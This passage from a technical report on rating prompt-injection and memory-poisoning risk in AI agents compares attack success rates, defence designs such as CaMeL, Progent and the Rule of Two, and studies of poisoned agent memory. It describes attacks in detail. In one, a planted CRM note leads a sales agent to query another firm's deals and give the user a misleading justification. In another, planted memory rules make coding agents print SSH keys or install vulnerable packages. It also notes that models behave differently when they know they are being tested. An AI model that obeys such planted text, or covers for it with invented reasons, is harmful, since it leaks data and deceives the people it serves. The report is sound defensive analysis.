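Switching to another model in the same family can undo much of the improvement. GPT-6 Sol's rate is about 14 times GPT-6 Astra's, so if an organisation approves an agent based on Astra's rate and later moves it to Sol, the agent needs a new rating.

The switch can also happen automatically. Anthropic's Fable models have passed some requests to a fallback model when a safety classifier flagged them. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that in the attack tests in Claude Fable 5.1's system card, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. In July, the fallback for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, against which attacks in the coding test succeeded five times as often. A safeguard against the misuse of a model for hacking can therefore expose a deployment to prompt injection. An assessor should use the fallback's attack success rate for any request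 that an attacker can push onto it.

New releases also need fresh tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it adjusted them before releasing them in November 2026. Jailbreaks differ from injections, but the finding is a reason not to assume that each version improves on the last in every respect.

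#### An agent in a customer database

The table has no row for workflow agents with standing credentials, but Reco, a company that sells security software, tested one. It was a sales agent running Claude Fable in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building agents on customer records. The testers put a fake internal note in one customer's record, telling the agent to look up another company's deals. The agent ran the query, even though its standing instructions told it to treat such fields as data and never obey them.

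The agent also gave the user a plausible reason for the lookup, presenting it as a check that would stop the user from interfering with an existing deal. An employee asked to approve the query would probably have agreed. Reco's example gives no success rate, and the company benefits when buyers worry about agents. The example does show that a clear written rule, a common defence that is easy to add, can fail even with a model that does well in developers' tests.

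### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The attack success rates of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 are not comparable, because the two tests use different attacks, tasks and goals. They also count attempts differently. OpenAI's figure for Astra is an average per attack, while Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 attempts against Opus 5. If every attack on Astra had the same 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time, which is higher than Opus 5's rate.

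The source of the attacks matters as much as their number. OpenAI measured Astra's 0.21% with its GPT-Red evaluations after also training Astra against GPT-Red. A model may learn to resist one attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to another's. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training. For the same reason, Gray Swan's tests, which both companies use, are a better check on prompt injection than the GPT-Red evaluations.

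Tests also differ in what counts as a successful attack. One may require the agent to send data to an attacker, while another only requires it to call a tool or print a phrase. Automatic graders add errors, and because an attack can fool the grader as well as the model, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They also warn against comparing attack success rates across the 12 defences, because they tested each one on its original benchmark.

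Attack success rates are much safer to compare within a single test than across tests. In Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and Opus 5 improved on its 2.6% a month later. The earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 also covered Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with attack success rates as high as 92%. Those results support the claim that Anthropic was ahead at the time, but they are about a year old, and all three developers have since released new models.

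### From a success rate to a likelihood

NIST divides likelihood into two parts, how often attackers try and how often their attempts succeed, and a success rate measures only the second. TechRepublic therefore cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

A hypothetical comparison shows how much the frequency of attacks, which the success rate leaves out, can matter. Attacks on the shop's email assistant succeed 0.2% of the time, and it receives 500 malicious emails a year, so the shop can expect one hijacking a year. Attacks on the shop's computer-use agent succeed 17.8% of the time, but it opens only three internal websites, where a malicious instruction appears once in ten years, so the shop can expect a hijacking about once in 56 years. The computer-use agent is much safer in this shop despite doing far worse in the laboratory, though that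 could change if it were allowed to browse the web.

The success rate also doesn't account for what the agent can reach. Cross's report sets GPT-6 Sol's result, in which 2.87% of attacks succeed, beside an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Multiplying the two figures would overstate the expected loss, because many hijacked agents can reach little of value and the IBM average includes only cases that became breaches. The result would be $169,000 per attack, or an implausible $84.5 million a year if the shop faced 500 attacks. Reco's query, for example, counted as a successful attack, but the harm would depend on whether the person who saw the result was allowed to see it.

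Test conditions may also differ from real use because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model is more careful during tests, attacks would succeed more often in real use than its system card reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of this behaviour. Reviewers found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

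These audits examined general behaviour, not resistance to injection, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes what the model does. The effect on injection tests could be small, because a planted instruction often looks out of place in real email too, and a model that treats it as suspect in a test may treat it as equally suspect at work. Assessors do not know how much to correct the test results, but they have a reason to test the agent on the organisation's own tasks and documents, which look less like a benchmark.

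### How much a lower rate is worth

Developers can point to fast progress. On OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker would now need about 476 attempts on average for one success, up from about 27, and each extra attempt is another chance to be detected. Protections outside the model can lower the rate further. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who puts the success rate at about zero when Claude Code combines Opus 5 with injection detectors and automatic mode. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts are consistent with his statement, but only for the scenarios it tried.

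Nasr and colleagues found that detectors are easy to install and useful against unsophisticated attackers, but stacking several of them did not stop an adaptive attacker.

Critics reply that a determined attacker needs only one success. Developers have conceded the point in general terms. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Nasr and colleagues add that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can only fail to break the defence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

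The two sides disagree partly about which attempts to count. The developers' argument about extra attempts assumes that the victim could see them. But an attacker can buy access to the same model, build a copy of the shop's assistant and practise on it until an email works, so that the shop receives only one message. The published tests allow 15, 100 or 200 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known gradient attack that makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to find a short string of text. That attack needs access to a model's internals, which the companies behind Claude and GPT do not sell, but the search and reinforcement-learning attacks need only the model's answers.

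An attacker who practises on a copy of the agent has to guess the shop's standing instructions, tools and filters, so an email that works on the copy may fail on the original. The model's developer may also notice a customer who sends thousands of injections. Nobody has published a measurement of how often attacks rehearsed on a copy also work against a well-defended commercial agent, and that figure would do more to settle the dispute than another test with 200 attempts.

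The value of a lower success rate depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose the shop receives 500 malicious emails a year, each with the same chance of working. It can expect about 19 hijackings a year at 3.77%, and about one at 0.21%. If each hijacking costs $100 in wrongly issued refunds, losses fall in proportion to the success rate, and the better model saves the shop about $1,800 a year. If a single hijacking exposes the whole customer database, the first one does nearly all the damage. The chance of at least one hijacking in a year falls only from almost 100% to about 65%, so the shop would gain more by limiting what the assistant can access.

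## Experiments on designs that limit a hijacked agent

Some defences assume that an injection will eventually work and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. A sandbox is the familiar example, but in the MATRA ratings a sandbox alone left the risk of data theft unchanged, because the agent could still email the data. Researchers have therefore built designs that control which tool calls the agent makes, in what order and with what contents.

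Several of these designs come with a guarantee, a property that follows from how the software works and holds regardless of what the model does. A guarantee is better evidence than a low attack success rate, which depends on how hard the testers tried to break the design. But each guarantee covers only part of the agent's behaviour and holds only under assumptions that a particular deployment may not meet.

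### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

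| Pattern | How it works | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Instructions hidden in the results | A wrong choice from the list, if the request itself contains an injection | Developers have to foresee every request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Extra tool calls | The contents of the planned calls | The agent cannot change its plan when it learns something new |
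| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer; a later step combines the answers | One document affecting how the agent treats the others | A wrong answer about the malicious document | The task has to divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools; a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | Whatever the quarantined model writes | The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data |
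| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tool calls that are not in the program | The data that moves through the program | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | An injection in the message affecting the final answer | The query itself | The answer ignores details that the query left out |

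Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. Instructions hidden in a file could make an ordinary agent send other documents to an attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly marked as an invoice, but the attacker could get the same result by submitting a convincing invoice.

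Context minimisation addresses attacks by the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the message. The model then writes a reply using the query results.

### An email assistant under two patterns

One of the paper's ten case studies covers an assistant that searches its user's mail and calendar and sends messages. Suppose the user tells it to answer an email with the information the sender wants, based on recent mail. The sender is an attacker who has hidden instructions in the email for the model to look for confidential plans.

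Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to its calls before it opens the email. It will read the message, search the mailbox and send a reply, and the hidden text cannot add a call that deletes mail. But the model still reads the email before it fills in the search terms and the reply, so the attacker can influence both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reply that carries secrets in non-printing characters, which even a careful user might miss when checking the draft.

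Under the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model never receives the email. It has the quarantined model extract the sender's request and gets back a placeholder, which it passes to later steps without receiving the text behind it. Ordinary software fills in the real text when it calls the tool, so the attacker can no longer influence the model that has the tools. However, the quarantined model drafts the reply and needs the user's private mail to do so. The attacker could get that mail without an extra tool call, because the planned reply already goes to the attacker.

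Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect neither pattern to make this assistant much less useful, since it should seldom take instructions from incoming mail. The case studies are worked designs rather than experiments, so no measurement supports that expectation.

### Weaknesses left in the case studies

Hirschberg (2026), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, counts eight of the ten case studies as still having a weakness. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring for the weaknesses that the patterns leave, but the original paper does state a weakness in each of the eight. For example, a résumé can still raise its own ranking, and a user can persuade a medicines chatbot to leave out a drug's contraindications.

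The total could be anywhere from six to nine, depending on how one treats three cases. Hirschberg says the count uses the most constrained design that the paper grades. For an assistant that organises files, that would be the action selector, but Hirschberg uses a looser design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action selector "trivially immune", though it loses most of the assistant's ability to search flexibly. For a booking assistant, the two strongest designs have no security grade, so the count relies on a weaker one. Hirschberg also leaves out a coding agent for which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a successful injection unlikely, not impossible.

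Hirschberg's explanation, which is more useful than the number, is that the patterns fix the verb of a tool call, such as "send", but leave its object open, such as the recipient or the text. This is slightly overstated, because a map-reduce design that allows only yes or no also restricts the content. The two cases outside the count restrict content too. The medical chatbot's summary of symptoms has no free-text fields, and the coding agent sees outside documentation only as strictly formatted descriptions of functions, so it can no longer read explanations or example code.

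### CaMeL

CaMeL is a working system based on the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. It has not seen any email, file or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
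3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. It cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and attaches the same information to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

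The program determines which tools the agent can call, and the policies determine what data those calls may carry. An operator can turn off the policies and keep the rest of CaMeL, so a test result means little unless readers know whether the policies were on.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With CaMeL's policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%). With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with policies on. Strict policies can block legitimate work as well as attacks. In the email assistant example, a rule against sending private mail to outsiders would stop the attack, but it would also stop the user from answering a genuine sender's question.

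Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97 of them, the attack required a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. Any design that plans before reading untrusted data should stop most of those, so planning first accounts for about two-thirds of a perfect score on this test, and the other 47 combinations are the main test of the policies.

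#### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program. The text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool the agent called. The attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies off.

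The guarantee also does not cover a user who asks the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies. If an attacker replaces the document, the agent pays the attacker while doing what the user asked. CaMeL's developers encountered this case in their evaluation and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's record of where values came from is a form of information-flow control. Such a system labels data by source and secrecy, combines the labels whenever it combines the data, and checks them before a sensitive action. In the strongest version, researchers prove noninterference, meaning that changing secret data cannot change anything an outsider can observe. Under a similar property, changing untrusted data cannot change trusted actions.

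The labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a program that marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. If the program then emails an outsider only when the mark is present, the email reveals that the balance is high. An outside attacker would have trouble using this gap, because the privileged model writes the program before it reads any untrusted text, but operators might assume the protection is complete. FIDES, another system, has a proof for one fixed agent loop but deliberately does not track secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch.

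Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof of noninterference, and tested an agent written in it on the same banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The language makes this possible by letting a program endorse untrusted data, which means explicitly declaring that it will trust that data.

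Both successful attacks relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent cannot complete the user's task either. The proof establishes that the damage cannot spread beyond what the program endorsed, but not that the endorsement was wise.

### Programmable permissions

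Progent controls an agent with rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules for each task from the user's request alone. If an employee asked the shop's assistant to summarise the day's support mail, the rules would let it read mail but not send any.

Agents sometimes need new permissions partway through a task, so the language model can propose changes to the rules after a tool returns a result. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. The change takes effect automatically unless it would allow a call that the old rules did not, in which case it needs approval. For example, an injection in a support email might cause the language model to propose a rule that allows sending mail, but the solver would flag the change for approval.

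On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. However, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in these tests to simulate a careless user. The guarantee had no effect in that setting, so the results measure how well GPT-4o writes rules.

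In their AgentDojo tests of other settings, the initial rules alone, with no updates, cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, it fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which helps because people tend to approve requests without much thought when there are many. But the reviewer in an experiment knows what to look for, unlike most of the users in Anthropic's test of Claude Code.

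*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's protection is only as good as its rules, and that a malicious tool result could lead an update to relax them. The paper also notes that Progent cannot stop attacks on the agent's text output. The approval step answers the objection about updates if someone checks them properly, but it does not help if the initial rules were too broad. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

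### Tests in other settings

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases after a recent model had resisted every case selected from an existing set. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter that screens incoming text, and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with the filter but only 27.5% with CaMeL. All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 cases. If so, three attacks succeeded against the filter and one against CaMeL. That difference is too small to rank the two defences on security, but the difference in completed tasks is much clearer.

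#### Agents that pass text to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the lead agent to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and the attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The lead agent's program put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

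The system as a whole did not keep CaMeL's guarantee, even though each agent in it did. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in almost any hierarchy of such agents that has a tool returning untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps tool results out of the instructions.

They then tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with policies off. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

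Attack success against GPT-5.5 was already 0% without CaMeL, so on this benchmark, a company adding CaMeL to that model would lose usefulness and gain no measured security. The company would still have a reason to use CaMeL, because its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has written yet, and a benchmark of fixed attacks cannot measure that protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against the model without CaMeL.

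#### Agents that use a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted both approaches to a coding agent that issues one shell command at a time. The table shows results on 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and defence. A dash marks missing data.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
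|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success, and the only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations of the defences. The CaMeL-style version kept a fixed policy on what commands may do but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. Progent's rules also suit tools with named arguments better than free-form commands, which can do almost anything.

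The scoring may also understate the benefit. A language model graded each run and counted the agent as compromised if it even partly followed the injected instructions. A run could therefore count as a successful attack even if the defence blocked the hijacked agent's command, as designed. A fairer test would check whether the harmful change or data transfer took place.

### The Rule of Two

Few organisations will rebuild an agent around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply on paper. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

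- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta beyond data theft to other harmful actions, since changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment.

Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The shop's assistant has to answer strangers about their orders, so in practice the rule depends on human approval, the control with the weakest record.

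Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". Such an agent can do harm without any private data. Meta's example is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, which a hijacker could use to post spam. In its text, Meta accepts that the rule is not sufficient on its own and does not cover excessive privileges, agent mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false answers.

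The rule also covers only one session and one agent. Memory poisoning gets around it, because a later session can begin with a stranger's text in the agent's notes even if the agent opens no outside mail. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows the equivalent problem in a team of agents that handles payments, where an agent can satisfy the rule on its own and still receive an outsider's text through another agent. The paper's check maps every path that text can take through the team and reports a violation if outsiders' text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state. The team passed only after it was redesigned so that models read only a few extracted fields from what a sender wrote.

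### Rating the content of permitted actions

An assessor can easily credit a design with more than it guarantees. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, gives its top score on untrusted input only to designs that prevent such input from determining consequential actions or their parameters. It names plan-then-execute as an example. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, however, untrusted input can still determine the parameters under plan-then-execute. An organisation using it could therefore get the top score even though an attacker can still write the text of its emails.

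Rating the choice of action and its content separately is safer. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a fixed plan to look up the sender's orders, reply to the sender, and issue a refund if a parcel is late. The software takes the sender's identity from a verified account, not from the text of the email. A hijacked assistant can then no longer fetch other customers' records or write to anyone else. The shop can confirm this by inspecting the software, without estimating how often injections work.

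The size of the refund still comes from a model that reads the email. If the shop receives 500 malicious emails a year and 0.2% of them work, it can expect one hijacking a year, the same as before the redesign. With no limit on refunds, that hijacking could cost as much as the payment account holds. A rule that rejects any refund above $50 would cap the expected loss at $50 a year, even if the attack success rate stayed at 0.2%.

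## Experiments on poisoned memory and multi-agent systems

A refund cap limits what a hijacked agent can do in one session. If the agent keeps notes, text in an email it reads today can change what it does weeks later, when nobody is looking at that email. In a multi-agent system, the same text can pass from an agent that reads outside mail to one that makes payments.

### From an email to a later payment

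Suppose an attacker emails the shop's assistant that a supplier has a new bank account. After reading the email, the assistant has to save the false number, retrieve it in a later session and use it in a payment. The success rate is the product of three conditional rates, each covering only the cases that passed the step before:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

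If these rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. Halving any one rate halves that figure, so a control at any step can make the attack less likely to succeed.

The 12% applies to one later session, but the note stays in memory. Suppose the shop pays the supplier ten times, and a saved note has an independent 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of diverting each payment. The chance of at least one false payment is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 54%. It can never exceed 60%, the chance that the assistant saves the note. Treating the payments as ten independent 12% attempts would wrongly give 72%.

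*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured each step of the attack in 310 cases on 24 set-ups, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes) with four memory systems and three models. On average, the malicious content was in memory in 84.2% of cases, a later session recalled it in 76.1%, the agent adopted it in 53.7%, and the intended harm followed in 50.3%. Among the cases that reached each step, the share that passed it was therefore 84.2%, 90.4%, 70.6% and 93.7%. Storage and recall filtered out little of the malicious content, and the largest drop came when the agent had to decide whether to rely on what it had recalled.

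Chen and colleagues measured the 50.3% under conditions that favoured the attacker. They wrote each later task so that it would naturally call for the poisoned memory, and in some cases the malicious content came in a direct message to the agent. They ran each case once per set-up, and the rate of full success ranged from 34% to 65% across the set-ups.

### What access the attacker needs

Early attacks differed widely in the access they required. AgentPoison (2024) requires direct access to the agent's memory, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). At the shop, an attacker with that access would be an employee or an intruder, the kind of attacker Kim and colleagues had in mind.

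MINJA (2025) poisons an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats MINJA's main results, success rates of over 95% for getting content into memory and over 70% for the full attack on most datasets, but notes that the tests largely used idealised conditions. An attacker who can only send queries can harm other people only if those people share a memory with the attacker.

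The attack in *Zombie Agents* (2026) needs only a web page that the agent visits. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the attack works only if the agent stores the same payload hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

Newer attacks need only one document, email or tool result. Anyone can email the shop, so its assistant should have a much higher likelihood rating than Researcher, which was rated 1 on the assumption that only the owner could update its memory.

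### Planted rules in coding agents

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied what happens once malicious text is already in memory. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each, in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. Memory in this workspace consists of plain text files, and the researchers planted one rule in each of three kinds:

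- An instruction file, which the agent loads automatically, required new Python files to include code that prints the user's private SSH key, a login credential. The rule called this licence auditing.
- A knowledge file, which the agent reads if it seems relevant, told it to install a package version with known vulnerabilities.
- A behaviour file, which holds general preferences, told it to recommend an Amex card in every answer about finance.

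The agent then received an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm. The table shows how often it followed the planted rule in ten trials.

| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each column pairs a different goal with a different file, so the results cannot show whether the goal or the file made an attack work. Ten trials are also so few that zero successes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

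A low rate does not always mean that the model resisted. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it copied the instruction into the automatically loaded file, the most trusted one in the workspace, and told the user to install the package.

#### Later sessions

In a second experiment, the agent did three tasks in sequence, and the first and third could trigger the attack. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the rule was still in the file after all ten sequences. GPT-5.2 removed it every time and GPT-5.5 in eight of ten. When Opus noticed the card rule, it typically flagged it and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is sensible when an agent is editing someone else's files, but it leaves the rule there for the next model. A user who runs low on tokens might switch from Opus to Haiku, which often obeyed the key rule. Gadgil and colleagues did not test such a switch.

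Haiku exposed the key in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the last. The researchers attribute the rise to key-printing code that Haiku wrote into the project in the first session and later treated as normal practice. With ten trials, the difference could be due to chance, but if the explanation is right, deleting the rule from memory would leave another copy of the attack in the code. Haiku's package installations fell from 80% to 10% because the package was already installed.

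The order of attacks also mattered. When the package rule came first, Opus installed the package in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%, but neither installed it when the key rule came first. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the blatant key rule made the models more suspicious. But Opus still installed the package in 70% of trials after rejecting the card rule, so rejecting one attack does not reliably protect a model against the next.

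*Bad Memory* measures only the later steps of the chain. In early trials, the researchers found it hard to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own files, but they don't report how often it worked. However, a user can copy a malicious configuration from an online forum, and Cisco researchers used a malicious package to change Claude Code's memory before Anthropic blocked that route. The *Bad Memory* researchers recommend human review of changes to important files and stricter limits on what low-trust files can override, but they test no defences.

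### How often agents save what they read

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents with hidden payloads and measured how often the models saved false memories. When the attack aimed to make an agent take a harmful action, a simple fake user review got GPT-5.5 to save the false memory 2.5% of the time. A payload that an attacking model had refined with feedback from a critic model succeeded 91.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 0% and 6.5%. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that attackers will find it hard to write to memory. However, these assistants have a tool for saving memories, whereas Gadgil's agents had to change trusted files.

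The attack also worked in 24 of 25 cases on each of the ChatGPT and Claude websites. Pulipaka and colleagues chose those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so 96% is not an estimate of the general success rate.

The full attack on agents succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the false memory, depending on the model, and in 0% to 5% when it was not. The product formula can overstate the success rate when it combines rates from separate tests. GPT-5.4's separate rates for related requests are 97%, 98% and 83%, which multiply to 79%, more than the highest full-attack rate for any model. The formula is correct only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step.

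The agent's design can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once the content was in memory, it changed later behaviour in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Across the five attack types that apply to both agents, the full attack succeeded about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 44% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Hermes's approach helps it remember useful information but also makes it easier to attack.

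### How long poison lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious passage to one tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna, in 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions. In the last two columns, the first figure is for a plain payload and the second is for one optimised against that memory system.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
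|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

The retrieval column already reflects failed saves, so an assessor should multiply it only by the column to its right. With Letta, the plain payload affected 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of runs, which suggests that it affected either nearly every later task in a run or none. A-MEM had more affected runs, but a smaller share of the later tasks in each was affected. An assessor should give more weight to the share of runs if one false payment does most of the damage, and to the share of tasks if small losses add up.

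The optimised payload for Mem0 hijacked the session in which it arrived 9.7% of the time, but affected later sessions in 39.8% of runs. A test that stops after one session would therefore miss much of the payload's effect.

In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack's effect faded in four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta. Filling the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations before the attack reduced Letta's rate to zero. Memora's rate fell to 5.3% of tasks, but 45.2% of its runs still had at least one harmful session. What the memory holds before an attack can therefore reverse the ranking of two systems.

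Poisoned memories also led to new ones, because an agent that obeyed a false memory could save a record of what it had done. With A-MEM and the optimised payload, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included entries saved after the attack, and 13% contained only such entries, so deleting the original note would not have stopped that 13%.

### Controls on memory

The easiest control to add is an instruction telling the model not to save memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions, then let the attacker adapt to each. The table gives the share of false memories saved when the attacker was trying to change the assistant's answers. "Refined" instructions come from an automatic search for better wording, and "marked" means simpler instructions combined with tags around outside text.

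| Model | No defence | Refined | Refined, adaptive attack | Marked | Marked, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
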